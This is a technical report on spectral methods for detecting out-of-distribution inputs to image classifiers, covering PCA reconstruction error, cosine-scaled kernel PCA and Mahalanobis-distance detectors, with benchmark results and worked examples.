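# Kernel PCA and other spectral methods for detecting out-of-distribution inputs

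## What out-of-distribution detection is and how it is measured

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising, while a trained model is in use, inputs that come from a different distribution than its training data. Inputs from the training distribution are called in-distribution (ID). OOD detection is needed because a classifier produces an answer for every input, even unsuitable ones. For example, ImageNet-1K, a standard collection of about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, has a class for sea lions but none for the Galápagos fur seal. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) report in *In or Out?* that ImageNet classifiers often labelled photographs of the fur seal "sea lion". A network trained on a larger set of labels that included fur seals classified 92% of the photographs correctly, which shows that they contain enough information to tell the animals apart.

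A classifier can also confidently assign a known class to an input that doesn't resemble it. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, collected 2,000 photographs of things outside ImageNet-1K, such as verdigris (the green crust on old copper), to which ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, assigned a known class with high confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, which gave its top class an average probability of 91%.

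Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) noted in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark for detectors, that the field had been working without a formal definition of OOD, and they proposed one. Roughly, a distribution is OOD relative to the training distribution if some region holds nearly all of its probability and practically none of the training distribution's. The definition covers inputs together with their labels, so a picture of a car is OOD for a dataset of labelled animals. Benchmarks simplify this by treating an image as OOD if it belongs to none of the training classes. A blurred photograph of a dog is therefore still ID for a classifier that has a dog class, since "dog" is still the right answer. A detector that measures only how unusual an input looks may well flag the blurred dog. The "full-spectrum" version of the benchmark adds such images to the ID test set, so flagging them counts as an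 error there.

### Features, logits and anomaly scores

An image classifier has two parts. Many layers turn the input $x$ into a list of numbers, the feature vector $z$, and one last linear layer turns $z$ into a raw score for each class, the logits $\ell$. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities:

$$\ell = Wz + b, \qquad p_c = \frac{e^{\ell_c}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j}}.$$

The softmax probabilities sum to one over the known classes, so none can be assigned to "none of these". The exponential also turns a modest lead in the logits into near-certainty. With ten classes, a logit 6 above each of the other nine gives a probability of 98%.

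A detector computes an anomaly score $S(x)$ and flags the input as OOD if $S(x) > \tau$, where $\tau$ is a threshold. Otherwise it accepts the input as ID. In this report, a higher score always means that the input is less like the training data, though many papers use the opposite sign. Most of the detectors discussed below are post-hoc, meaning that they work on an already trained network without changing it. The threshold is usually set so that the detector accepts a high share of ID data, typically 95%. This requires no OOD data, which is useful because people who deploy a classifier rarely have a sample of the OOD inputs it will receive.

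Papers on spectral detectors compare them with three simpler scores. The oldest is the maximum softmax probability, from Hendrycks and Gimpel, which treats low confidence in the winning class as the sign of an OOD input:

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = -\max_c p_c.$$

*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits the same paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and describes that paper's score as a baseline that was still not trivial to beat.

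The energy score, which Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, introduced, pools all the logits into one number, with a temperature $T$ that is 1 in the simplest case:

$$S_{\text{energy}}(x) = -T \log \sum_c e^{\ell_c / T}.$$

The two scores can disagree because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged and lowers the energy by 5. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. The network gave an ordinary CIFAR-10 image and a photograph of a house number top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, which barely distinguish them, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11. *TriScore* (2026) keeps the energy formula and only subtracts each class's average logit first, because a classifier can favour some classes whatever the input.

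The third yardstick, from Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, scales all feature vectors to unit length and takes the distance from the new one to the $k$-th closest training vector, $\bar z_{(k)}$:

$$S_{k\text{NN}}(x) = \left\lVert \frac{z}{\lVert z \rVert} - \bar z_{(k)} \right\rVert.$$

Of the three, only this one uses $z$ directly, which is useful because the logits discard some of the information in $z$. The CIFAR-10 network that Sun and colleagues used has 512 features and ten logits, so $W$ maps 512 dimensions to ten, and $z$ can move in at least 502 independent directions without changing any logit. An input could be very unusual along those directions without affecting the softmax or energy score.

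### FPR95 and AUROC

Hendrycks and Gimpel point out that accuracy is a poor measure for detectors, because when OOD inputs are rare, a detector that accepts every input is nearly always right. Two other metrics have become standard.

FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts as ID when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs. A lower FPR95 is better. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen ID input, with ties counting half. A detector that guesses at random has an AUROC of 50%, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 100%.

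Suppose twenty ID images have the scores 1 to 20, one at each whole number, and five OOD images have the scores 10.5, 18.5, 24, 27 and 30. To accept 95% of the ID images, the detector must accept nineteen, so the threshold is 19. Two of the five OOD images score below that, so FPR95 is 40%. AUROC compares every OOD image with every ID image, which makes 100 pairs. The OOD image at 10.5 scores higher than ten ID images, the one at 18.5 scores higher than eighteen, and the other three score higher than all twenty. The OOD image therefore has the higher score in 88 of the 100 pairs, and AUROC is 88%.

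If one OOD image moves from 18.5 to 19.5, AUROC rises by one point, to 89%, while FPR95 halves to 20%. The two metrics can rank a pair of detectors differently because FPR95 depends entirely on what happens near one threshold, while AUROC averages over all thresholds.

Papers also differ in how they define FPR95. Sun and colleagues and Bitterwolf and colleagues use the definition given here. Zhang and colleagues count OOD inputs as the positives, so their FPR95 is the share of ID inputs that a detector flags when it catches 95% of the OOD inputs. On the original invented scores, catching at least 95% of the five OOD images means catching all five. The threshold then drops below 10.5 and the detector flags ten of the twenty ID images, so the false positive rate is 50% instead of 40%. AUROC is the same under either convention.

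Neither number depends on how rare OOD inputs are in practice. If one input in a thousand is OOD, a detector that accepts 95% of ID inputs raises about fifty false alarms for each OOD input, even with a perfect FPR95 of zero.

### The benchmark datasets

Nearly all the evidence comes from experiments that take a classifier trained on one dataset and use images from other datasets as the OOD inputs. The ID dataset is usually ImageNet-1K or CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images of 32 by 32 pixels. For CIFAR-10, common OOD sets are SVHN (house numbers), MNIST (handwritten digits), Textures, Places365 (scenes) and CIFAR-100, which has the same format as CIFAR-10 but 100 other classes.

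For ImageNet-1K, many papers use four test sets that Huang and Li (2021) assembled in *MOS*: plants from iNaturalist, scenes from SUN and from Places, and all of Textures. Huang and Li picked the categories by hand to avoid overlap with ImageNet, but the overlap turned out to be large. Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 random images from each commonly used set except SUN and counted how many showed an object from one of the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

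| OOD set for ImageNet-1K | Contents | Images | Share showing an ImageNet-1K class | Group in OpenOOD v1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 110 plant classes | 10,000 | 2.5% | far |
| SUN | 50 nature-related scene types | 10,000 | not inspected | not used |
| Places | 50 scene types | 10,000 | 59.5% | not used |
| Textures | textural patterns | 5,640 | 25.6% | far |
| OpenImage-O | varied photographs | 17,632 | 4.9% | far |
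| ImageNet-O | images that fooled a ResNet-50 | 2,000 | 20.2% | not used |
| SSB-hard | 980 other ImageNet categories | 49,000 | 41.6% | near |
| NINCO | 64 classes, each image checked by hand | 5,879 | none, by design | near |

Places includes hayfields, for example, and "hay" is an ImageNet class. A detector that correctly accepts a hayfield image is charged with a false acceptance, while a weaker one that misses the hay and flags the image is scored as correct. A lower FPR95 on Places or SSB-hard therefore may not mean a better detector, and differences on iNaturalist, OpenImage-O or NINCO deserve more weight. Comparisons on ImageNet-O are biased against the maximum softmax probability in particular, because Hendrycks and colleagues chose its images for that score's failure on them.

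The last column of the table refers to the distinction between near-OOD inputs, which closely resemble the training classes, and far-OOD inputs, which do not. In *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the benchmark, near-OOD sets differ from the ID set only in what the images depict, while far-OOD sets also differ plainly in style or domain. This division works well enough for CIFAR-10, where the near-OOD sets are CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which show other everyday objects, and the far-OOD sets show digits, textures and scenes. Far-OOD inputs can be easy to detect because their local pixel statistics may be enough to identify them, whatever the images depict.

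It is much harder to say what resembles the training data when there are 1,000 varied classes. For ImageNet-1K, Zhang and colleagues grouped the OOD sets by how difficult they were for existing detectors. "Near" on ImageNet therefore means roughly "difficult so far", and it would be circular to explain a detector's poor score on SSB-hard by saying that the set is near. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) instead embed the images with CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text, and cluster the OOD sets into near, mid and far using several distances between the embeddings. By that measure SVHN is mid for CIFAR-10 and far for Tiny ImageNet, so the label depends on both the training dataset and the OOD set.

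Many detectors have settings to choose, such as $k$ in the nearest-neighbour score or the number of directions a spectral detector keeps. Choosing them on the same OOD images used for testing also inflates results, and according to Zhang and colleagues, several earlier papers did this. OpenOOD v1.5 sets aside separate OOD images for tuning, from categories that do not occur in the test.

### Principal component analysis and the word "spectral"

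The nearest-neighbour detector has to store a feature vector for every training image. Principal component analysis (PCA) condenses the same cloud of vectors into a mean and a few directions. Given training feature vectors $z_1, \dots, z_N$ with $m$ entries each, it first centres them by subtracting their mean $\mu$, and then forms the $m \times m$ covariance matrix

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (z_i - \mu)(z_i - \mu)^\top.$$

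The diagonal entries of $\Sigma$ are the variances of the individual features, and each off-diagonal entry measures how much two features rise and fall together. An eigenvector of $\Sigma$ is a direction $u$ that the matrix only rescales, $\Sigma u = \lambda u$, where the factor $\lambda$ is the eigenvalue. Because $\Sigma$ is a covariance matrix, $\lambda$ is the variance of the data along $u$ when $u$ has length one. We can always choose perpendicular eigenvectors, so they form a new set of axes for the feature space. The data vary most along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue.

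Take four training vectors with two features each: (8, 7), (2, 1), (6, 3) and (4, 5). Their mean is (5, 4), and centring gives (3, 3), (−3, −3), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The covariance matrix is

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalue 9 along the diagonal direction (1, 1) and eigenvalue 1 along (1, −1). The first direction alone carries nine tenths of the total variance.

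The final step is to keep the $q$ eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues as the columns of a matrix $U_q$. These eigenvectors span the principal subspace, and $U_q U_q^\top (z - \mu)$ is the part of the centred feature vector $z - \mu$ that lies in it. In the example with $q = 1$, a new input with features (8, 5) becomes (3, 1) after centring. Its part inside the subspace is (2, 2), which leaves a residual of (1, −1). The length of the residual is the reconstruction error, the simplest spectral anomaly score.

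Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, omit the division by $N$. This multiplies every eigenvalue by $N$ but does not change the directions. They keep a fixed number of eigenvectors, whereas Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier keep enough to reach a chosen share of the variance.

The eigenvalues of a matrix make up its spectrum, and "spectral" here describes any detector that builds its score from the eigenvectors or singular vectors of a matrix computed from the model. Singular vectors generalise eigenvectors to matrices that are not square. If the centred feature vectors form the rows of an $N \times m$ matrix, its right singular vectors are the eigenvectors of $\Sigma$, and its squared singular values are $N$ times the eigenvalues (in the example the singular values are 6 and 2, and their squares 36 and 4). The matrix can also hold gradients, or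 the values of a kernel, a function that gives the inner product of two inputs after a fixed and usually non-linear mapping. A spectral detector can keep the directions with small eigenvalues. The Mahalanobis distance uses every direction and divides the deviation along each by the spread of the training data in that direction, so a small step in a direction where the training data hardly vary can count for more than a large step along the main axis.

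## Scoring an input by its distance from the principal subspace

The simplest spectral detector uses the reconstruction error as its whole anomaly score. Setting it up takes one pass over the training set, to fit the mean $\mu$ and the top $q$ eigenvectors $U_q$. After that the detector no longer needs the training features, and it never needs class labels or OOD examples. For a new input, it centres the feature vector $z$, subtracts the projection onto the principal subspace, and takes the length of what remains:

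$$e(x) = \left\lVert (z - \mu) - U_q U_q^\top (z - \mu) \right\rVert.$$

There is a second way to write this score. Let the columns of $U_p$ be the $m - q$ eigenvectors that the detector discarded. Fang and colleagues prove that

$$e(x) = \left\lVert U_p^\top (z - \mu) \right\rVert.$$

The proof is short. The $m$ eigenvectors together form a complete set of perpendicular axes, so $U_q U_q^\top + U_p U_p^\top = I$. Subtracting the projection onto the kept axes therefore leaves exactly the projection onto the discarded ones. If $t_j$ is the coordinate of $z - \mu$ along the $j$-th eigenvector, then

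$$e(x)^2 = \sum_{j=q+1}^{m} t_j^2.$$

The score depends only on the discarded coordinates and weights them all equally, however much the training data vary along each one. Over the training data, the average of $t_j^2$ is the eigenvalue $\lambda_j$, so the average squared error is the sum of the discarded eigenvalues. If a detector keeps 90% of the variance, its average squared error on the training data is 10% of the total variance.

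Both extreme choices of $q$ are poor. With $q = 0$ the error is just the distance from the mean, and with $q = m$ it is zero for every input. In *Revisit PCA-based technique for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2023) aimed to keep about 90% of the variance. This took 256 of 2,048 directions for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K, but only 9 of 512 for a smaller network trained on CIFAR-10.

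### The Q and T-squared statistics

Statisticians worked out this score for factories long before anyone applied it to neural networks. Jackson and Mudholkar (1979), in *Control Procedures for Residuals Associated with Principal Component Analysis*, proposed tests for the residuals of a single observation and of a group of observations, as a way to find outliers in quality control. Engineers now call the squared reconstruction error the Q statistic, or the squared prediction error. They usually plot it next to a second number, Hotelling's $T^2$, which covers the directions that Q leaves out:

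$$Q = \sum_{j=q+1}^{m} t_j^2, \qquad T^2 = \sum_{j=1}^{q} \frac{t_j^2}{\lambda_j}.$$

Suppose that temperature and pressure in a reactor normally rise and fall together, and PCA keeps only the direction in which both rise. If both climb far beyond their usual range, $T^2$ is large and Q stays small. If the temperature climbs while the pressure drops, their usual relation no longer holds, and Q is large. *Optimising Kernel-based Multivariate Statistical Process Control* (2025) describes the $T^2$ and Q charts as complementary, and the monitoring scheme in *Monitoring multimode processes* (2020) counts a process as free of faults only if both values are within their limits. Using two charts produces more false alarms than using one, so *Statistical Process Monitoring based on Functional Data Analysis* (2025) allows each chart half of the overall false-alarm rate.

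For example, suppose three uncorrelated features have mean zero and variances 4, 1 and 0.01. The eigenvectors are then the coordinate axes, and if we keep $q = 2$ directions, the reconstruction error is the absolute value of the third feature.

| Input | Features | Reconstruction error | $T^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | (10, 0, 0) | 0 | 25 |
| C | (2, 1, 0.1) | 0.1 | 2 |

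If the training features follow a Gaussian distribution, 2.5% of ID inputs have an error above 0.22 and 2.5% have a $T^2$ above 7.4. With these values as limits, the two tests together wrongly flag about 5% of ID inputs. C is an ordinary input, one standard deviation from the mean along each axis, and it passes both tests. A is five standard deviations out along the third axis, and its error of 0.5 is above the limit. B is also five standard deviations out, but along the first axis, which the detector keeps. Its error is therefore zero, and a detector that uses only the reconstruction error ranks B as more normal than C. Adding $T^2$ would catch B, but not an OOD input that lies inside the subspace and close to the mean.

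Q can also miss a shift that affects only a few of many discarded directions. Ullah, Mengersen and colleagues (2021) point out in *Detection of cybersecurity attacks through analysis of web browsing activities* that an attack on a computer network may shift the traffic data along just one or two eigenvectors, and that the unaffected directions then only add noise to the score. With 256 of 2,048 directions kept, for example, Q adds up 1,792 squared coordinates. If the coordinates were independent Gaussians with equal variance $v$, Q would have a standard deviation of about $60v$ across ID inputs. A shift of five standard deviations in one coordinate would add only about $25v$, which is easy to miss.

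The second formula for $e(x)$ contains only the discarded minor components, the directions with small eigenvalues, so Ullah and colleagues are also wrong to object that the reconstruction error ignores them. Their method measures how widely a batch of new connections spreads along each eigenvector, and scores the connections only along eigenvectors where the spread is larger than expected from the training data. An OOD detector usually has to judge each input on its own, so it can't choose directions this way.

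### Early results on network features

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection With Subspace Techniques And Probabilistic Modeling Of Features* (Ndiour, Ahuja and Tickoo, 2020) applies the reconstruction error to the features of image classifiers. It starts from the premise that these features fill only part of their space. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the layer nearest the output had 512 features, but 29 directions held 99.5% of the variance. Features further from the output could be compressed much less, with 99.5% of the variance taking 239 of 256 directions in one layer and 463 of 512 in another.

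They compared two scores that resemble the engineers' pair. The first was the likelihood of the projected feature vector under distributions fitted to each class inside the subspace. The second was the reconstruction error, which they added because projection can place an OOD input among the ID data, where its likelihood is high. Input A in the example above is an extreme case, since its projection is exactly the mean.

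The table lists the AUROC of the reconstruction error for each layer tested, with the maximum softmax probability for comparison. LSUN is a collection of scene photographs.

| Training set | OOD set | Max. softmax | Layer nearest output | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 93.4 | 96.7 | 48.5 | 77.2 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 94.0 | 95.3 | 65.2 | 95.3 | – |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 74.3 | 76.8 | 79.3 | 93.2 | 93.1 |
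| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 84.7 | 92.8 | 97.1 | 98.4 | 98.3 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 93.0 | 96.0 | 94.2 | 85.2 | – |
| SVHN | LSUN | 92.5 | 96.0 | 94.5 | 90.1 | – |

In the layer nearest the output, the reconstruction error beat the softmax score in all six cases, by between 1.3 and 8.1 points. Results from the other layers were erratic. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the second layer did slightly worse than chance, while for CIFAR-100 the third layer was the best of all. Someone deploying a classifier could not know in advance how well each layer would do without OOD data. Ndiour and colleagues did use OOD data, in the form of images from Tiny ImageNet, to help choose how much variance to keep. The reconstruction error had a higher AUROC than their other score, the likelihood, in only 5 of the 20 combinations of layer and datasets. The OOD sets were also fairly easy to detect, since house numbers look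 nothing like the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10.

### Why the error fails on raw ImageNet features

On ImageNet-1K the plain method does very badly. Fang and colleagues applied it to the last features of a standard ResNet-50 and measured an average FPR95 of 84.41% and an average AUROC of 57.46% over iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures. With the same network, the maximum softmax probability had an average FPR95 of 66.95% and an average AUROC of 81.99%. The AUROC of the reconstruction error was 87.77% on Textures but only about 45% on SUN and Places, so a random photograph from SUN usually fits the ImageNet subspace better than a random ImageNet photograph does.

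Guan and colleagues found the same overlap between ID and OOD errors, and explained it by splitting the error into two factors. If $\theta$ is the angle between the centred feature vector and the principal subspace, then

$$e(x) = \lVert z - \mu \rVert \, \sin\theta.$$

The angles were smaller for ImageNet images than for images from any of the four OOD sets, so the subspace captures something specific to the training data. But the centred feature vectors of ImageNet images were also longer, which increased their distance from the subspace and counteracted the effect of the smaller angles.

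This can reverse the order of the scores, as a made-up example without centring shows. An ID feature vector of length 10 at 10 degrees from the subspace has an error of $10 \sin 10° = 1.74$, while an OOD vector of length 4 at 20 degrees has an error of $4 \sin 20° = 1.37$. The OOD vector is at a larger angle to the subspace but gets the lower anomaly score because it is shorter.

Guan and colleagues checked the difference in length with a calculation biased against their own explanation. Many networks set negative feature values to zero, which skews the features' distribution and may make an ordinary variance estimate too low. They gave the OOD features the largest correction that their model of a skewed distribution allows, a factor of about 1.45, and gave the ID features none. The average squared length was still highest for ImageNet, at 393, compared with 370 for iNaturalist, 335 for SUN,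 334 for Places and 388 for Textures. Textures is closest to ImageNet, which fits the split in Fang and colleagues' results, because the angle can determine the result when the lengths are nearly equal. Guan and colleagues leave open why ID features vary more.

In an extended version of their paper, Fang and colleagues also start from the difference in length but attribute the problem to centring. The detector has to subtract the ID mean $\mu$ from every feature vector, because the OOD mean is not known in advance. If OOD features have a different typical length, their mean differs from $\mu$, and subtracting $\mu$ leaves them off-centre. Fang and colleagues argue that projecting these off-centre vectors onto the subspace is misleading, and that this is why the errors separate ID from OOD inputs so poorly.

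The misplacement is real, but it can't explain why OOD errors are sometimes *smaller* than ID errors. Write $\mu_{\text{out}}$ for the mean of the OOD features. The average squared error over OOD inputs then has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^2\right] = \left\lVert U_p^\top (\mu_{\text{out}} - \mu) \right\rVert^2 + \text{(variance of OOD features along the discarded directions)}.$$

The first part comes from the misplacement and is never negative, so being off centre can only raise an OOD cloud's average error, which should make OOD inputs easier to detect. If typical errors on SUN and Places are lower than on ImageNet, the cause must be the second part, a smaller spread of the OOD features. Guan and colleagues' account, that OOD features are shorter once centred, therefore seems to explain the results below 50% better.

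### Scaling features to unit length

Both explanations suggest removing the differences in length. Fang and colleagues replace every feature vector $z$ by $z / \lVert z \rVert$, then compute the mean, the eigenvectors and the error from the scaled vectors. They took the idea from the nearest-neighbour detector of Sun and colleagues, which works notably worse without this scaling. The inner product of two scaled vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, so the method amounts to kernel PCA with a cosine kernel. Fang and colleagues call it CoP, for "cosine mapping followed by PCA". They found that keeping around 90% of the variance works well.

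Scaling the two made-up inputs puts their errors in the right order, with $\sin 10° = 0.17$ for the ID vector and $\sin 20° = 0.34$ for the OOD vector. On ImageNet-1K with the same ResNet-50, the average FPR95 fell from 84.41% to 58.40% and the average AUROC rose from 57.46% to 83.86%. Each table cell gives FPR95 and then AUROC, in percent.

| OOD set | PCA on raw features | CoP | Nearest neighbours | Max. softmax |
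|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 95.46 / 52.01 | 67.25 / 83.41 | 59.00 / 86.47 | 54.99 / 87.74 |
| SUN | 97.98 / 44.86 | 75.53 / 79.93 | 68.82 / 80.72 | 70.83 / 80.86 |
| Places | 97.99 / 45.19 | 82.48 / 73.83 | 76.28 / 75.76 | 73.99 / 79.76 |
| Textures | 46.22 / 87.77 | 8.33 / 98.29 | 11.77 / 97.07 | 68.00 / 79.61 |
| Average | 84.41 / 57.46 | 58.40 / 83.86 | 53.97 / 85.01 | 66.95 / 81.99 |

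Scaling fixes the worst of the failure, and the AUROC is now well above 50% on every set. It is less clear that scaling produces a good detector. CoP has a better average than the maximum softmax probability only because of Textures. On the other three sets, it accepts 75% of OOD images on average, against 67% for the softmax score, and it does worse on iNaturalist, the cleanest of the four.

The result on Textures also deserves some suspicion. Bitterwolf and colleagues found an ImageNet class in about a quarter of the Textures images they inspected, and a detector should accept those images. CoP accepts only 8% of the whole set, so it must be rejecting at least two thirds of the images that contain an ImageNet class. Its score seems to depend as much on the look of a close-up texture as on whether the object is unfamiliar.

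CoP's performance also depends on how the network was trained. Fang and colleagues repeated the test on a ResNet-50 trained with supervised contrastive learning, which pulls together the features of images from the same class and pushes apart those from different classes. CoP reached an average FPR95 of 35.47% on this network, ahead of nearest neighbours at 38.47%, the energy score at 40.33% and the maximum softmax probability at 51.21%. The pattern on CIFAR-10 was similar. CoP was behind nearest neighbours with standard training (37.78% against 30.77%) but slightly ahead with contrastive training (10.06% against 11.07%).

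CoP and the nearest-neighbour detector differ much more in speed and memory than in accuracy. For ImageNet-1K, the nearest-neighbour detector stores about 20 GiB of training features and takes about 16 milliseconds to search them for each image. CoP stores about 22 MiB and takes 0.035 milliseconds per image.

The length that CoP removes by scaling feature vectors can help detect OOD inputs. Guan and colleagues found that feature vectors were typically shorter for all four OOD sets than for ImageNet, so a short vector is some evidence that an input is OOD. They therefore keep PCA on the raw features, divide the error by the length of the feature vector, and multiply the result by another score that can still use the length. Fang and colleagues instead keep the scaling and apply a Gaussian kernel to the scaled features.

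## Low-variance directions and the Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis distance avoids the reconstruction error's sharp split between kept and discarded directions. Its square is usually written as

$$D^2(x) = (z - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z - \mu).$$

To see what the inverse does, write $\Sigma = U \Lambda U^\top$, where the columns of $U$ are the eigenvectors and $\Lambda$ has the eigenvalues on its diagonal. The eigenvectors are perpendicular and have length one, so $\Sigma^{-1} = U \Lambda^{-1} U^\top$. The entries of $U^\top (z - \mu)$ are the coordinates $t_j$ from the previous section, which gives

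$$D^2(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{t_j^2}{\lambda_j}.$$

The squared Mahalanobis distance is Hotelling's $T^2$ extended to every direction, so there is no cut-off $q$ to choose. Its weights $1/\lambda_j$ rise gradually as the variance $\lambda_j$ falls, whereas the weights in the reconstruction error jump from 0 to 1 at the cut-off.

In the earlier example, the variances along the three directions are 4, 1 and 0.01, and the squared Mahalanobis distances of inputs A, B and C are 25, 25 and 3. If the features are Gaussian, a threshold of 7.8 accepts 95% of ID inputs. This threshold accepts C, which is ID, and flags both A and B, even though B had a reconstruction error of zero.

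Each term $t_j^2 / \lambda_j$ averages 1 over the training data, however small $\lambda_j$ is. In a network with 512 features, the first nine directions may hold most of the variance, but they contribute less than 2% of the average squared distance. Most of the squared distance comes from directions in which the training data vary little. According to *Accurate and fast anomaly detection in industrial processes and IoT environments* (Tonini, Vandin and colleagues, 2024), the distance tends to the one computed from the remaining components alone as the leading components come to explain all the variance.

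### One mean per class, one shared covariance

The features of a classifier form a cluster for each class, which a single mean describes poorly. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, therefore measured the distance to the nearest class mean $\mu_c$:

$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x) = \min_c \, (z - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma_w^{-1} (z - \mu_c), \qquad \Sigma_w = \frac{1}{N} \sum_c \sum_{i:\, y_i = c} (z_i - \mu_c)(z_i - \mu_c)^\top.$$

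Here $y_i$ is the class label of training example $i$. The within-class covariance $\Sigma_w$ describes how examples scatter around their own class mean, and all classes share it. The original detector also shifted each input slightly towards its nearest class and combined distances from several layers. Most later work uses only the last layer of features.

A theoretical reason for sharing the covariance is that if the features of every class are Gaussian with the same covariance, the probability of each class given the features has exactly the form of a softmax classifier. This doesn't prove the converse, that the features of a softmax classifier are Gaussian, but it suggested the method. A practical reason is that a separate matrix for each class needs more examples per class than there are features, as Ahuja, Ndiour and colleagues (2019) point out in *Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features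 for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection*. ImageNet-1K has about 1,280 images per class and a ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, so a matrix fitted to one class would have more than 700 eigenvalues of exactly zero and no inverse. Pooling the classes gives 1.28 million examples for one matrix.

Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020) found the assumption implausible in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* A softmax classifier tells classes apart mainly by the direction of the feature vector, so each class tends to stretch outwards from the origin along its own direction, and the clusters should have different shapes. Kamoi and Kobayashi set out to explain why the detector still worked so well.

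### Directions the classifier hardly uses

Kamoi and Kobayashi first asked which directions matter for classification. They applied PCA to the 512 final features of a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and fitted simple classifiers to subsets of the components. Accuracy was 94.1% both with all 512 components and with only the first nine. With components 10 to 512, it fell to 20.5%, compared with 10% for guessing.

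They then computed the distance from a subset $J$ of the directions,

$$D_J^2(x) = \sum_{j \in J} \frac{t_j^2}{\lambda_j},$$

and used it to tell CIFAR-10 from SVHN. They did this both for the class-wise distance and for a simpler version that ignores the labels and measures from the overall mean. The table gives AUROC in percent.

| Directions used | From nearest class mean | From overall mean |
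|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 93.92 | 93.92 |
| 10 to 512 | 94.05 | 93.94 |
| 1 to 9 | 88.09 | – |

Dropping the nine directions with the most variance did not worsen detection, and neither did ignoring the class labels. The plain Euclidean distance from the mean, which the high-variance directions dominate, reached only 89.33%. Images of house numbers deviated more than CIFAR-10 images even along directions in which CIFAR-10 images hardly vary and which the classifier hardly uses. Kamoi and Kobayashi concluded that the Mahalanobis distance does not measure the classifier's confidence and works for a different reason than Lee and colleagues had thought.

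The nine directions in the accuracy test differ slightly from those in the middle column, because the class-wise distance in that column subtracts the class means before PCA. Ten class means span at most nine dimensions, so without that subtraction the first nine components probably capture the differences between classes, which would explain the 94.1%. The right-hand column uses the same components as the accuracy test and supports the same conclusion.

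Rippel, Mertens and Merhof (2020), in *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features*, independently found the same pattern when detecting defects such as scratches in photographs of manufactured goods. They took features from an ImageNet classifier and fitted one Gaussian to the photographs of flawless items. The components that revealed defects were those with little variance among flawless items. At the best layer of their EfficientNet-B4 network, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 96.7%, compared with 82.9% for the Euclidean distance. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation, without rotating to the eigenvectors, gave only 85.1%, so most of the gain came from taking correlations into account.

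Kamoi and Kobayashi also tested the full multi-layer detector, which needs some OOD examples for tuning, and found that its performance could depend heavily on which examples were used. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, the class-wise version tuned on SVHN had an AUROC of 98.4% on SVHN but 43.4% on LSUN, which is worse than chance. Tuning on LSUN instead raised the LSUN AUROC to 98.2%.

### Near-OOD inputs and the relative distance

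Low-variance directions can be much less useful when the OOD inputs resemble the training classes. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, trained a network on CIFAR-100 and used CIFAR-10 as the OOD set. The CIFAR-10 images had clearly larger distances than the CIFAR-100 images along the 120 directions with the most within-class variance, but similar average distances along the others. These other directions still contributed much of the total distance, and the overall AUROC was only about 75%.

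A simulation by Ren and colleagues shows how directions without any signal can make OOD inputs harder to detect with the Mahalanobis distance. They drew two classes with 1,024 features, each with a standard deviation of 0.25. The class means were −1 and +1 in the first feature and 0 in all the others. OOD inputs differed only in the first feature, where their means were −3 and +3. An OOD input is therefore about eight standard deviations from the nearest class mean in that feature, which adds about 64 to its squared distance. The other 1,023 features add about 1,023 to the squared distance of every input, with a standard deviation of about 45. This variation partly hides the difference in the first feature, and the AUROC was 83%.

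To remove the common part, Ren and colleagues subtract the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training data, with the overall mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$:

$$S_{\text{rel}}(x) = \min_c \, (z - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma_w^{-1} (z - \mu_c) \; - \; (z - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z - \mu).$$

Along directions where the class means coincide, the two Gaussians are nearly the same, so their terms cancel. Where the class means differ, the overall Gaussian is much wider, so its term is smaller and most of the class-wise distance remains. In the simulation, this relative Mahalanobis distance separated the inputs perfectly. On CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, it raised the AUROC from 74.9% to 81.0%, though the maximum softmax probability reached 80.1%.

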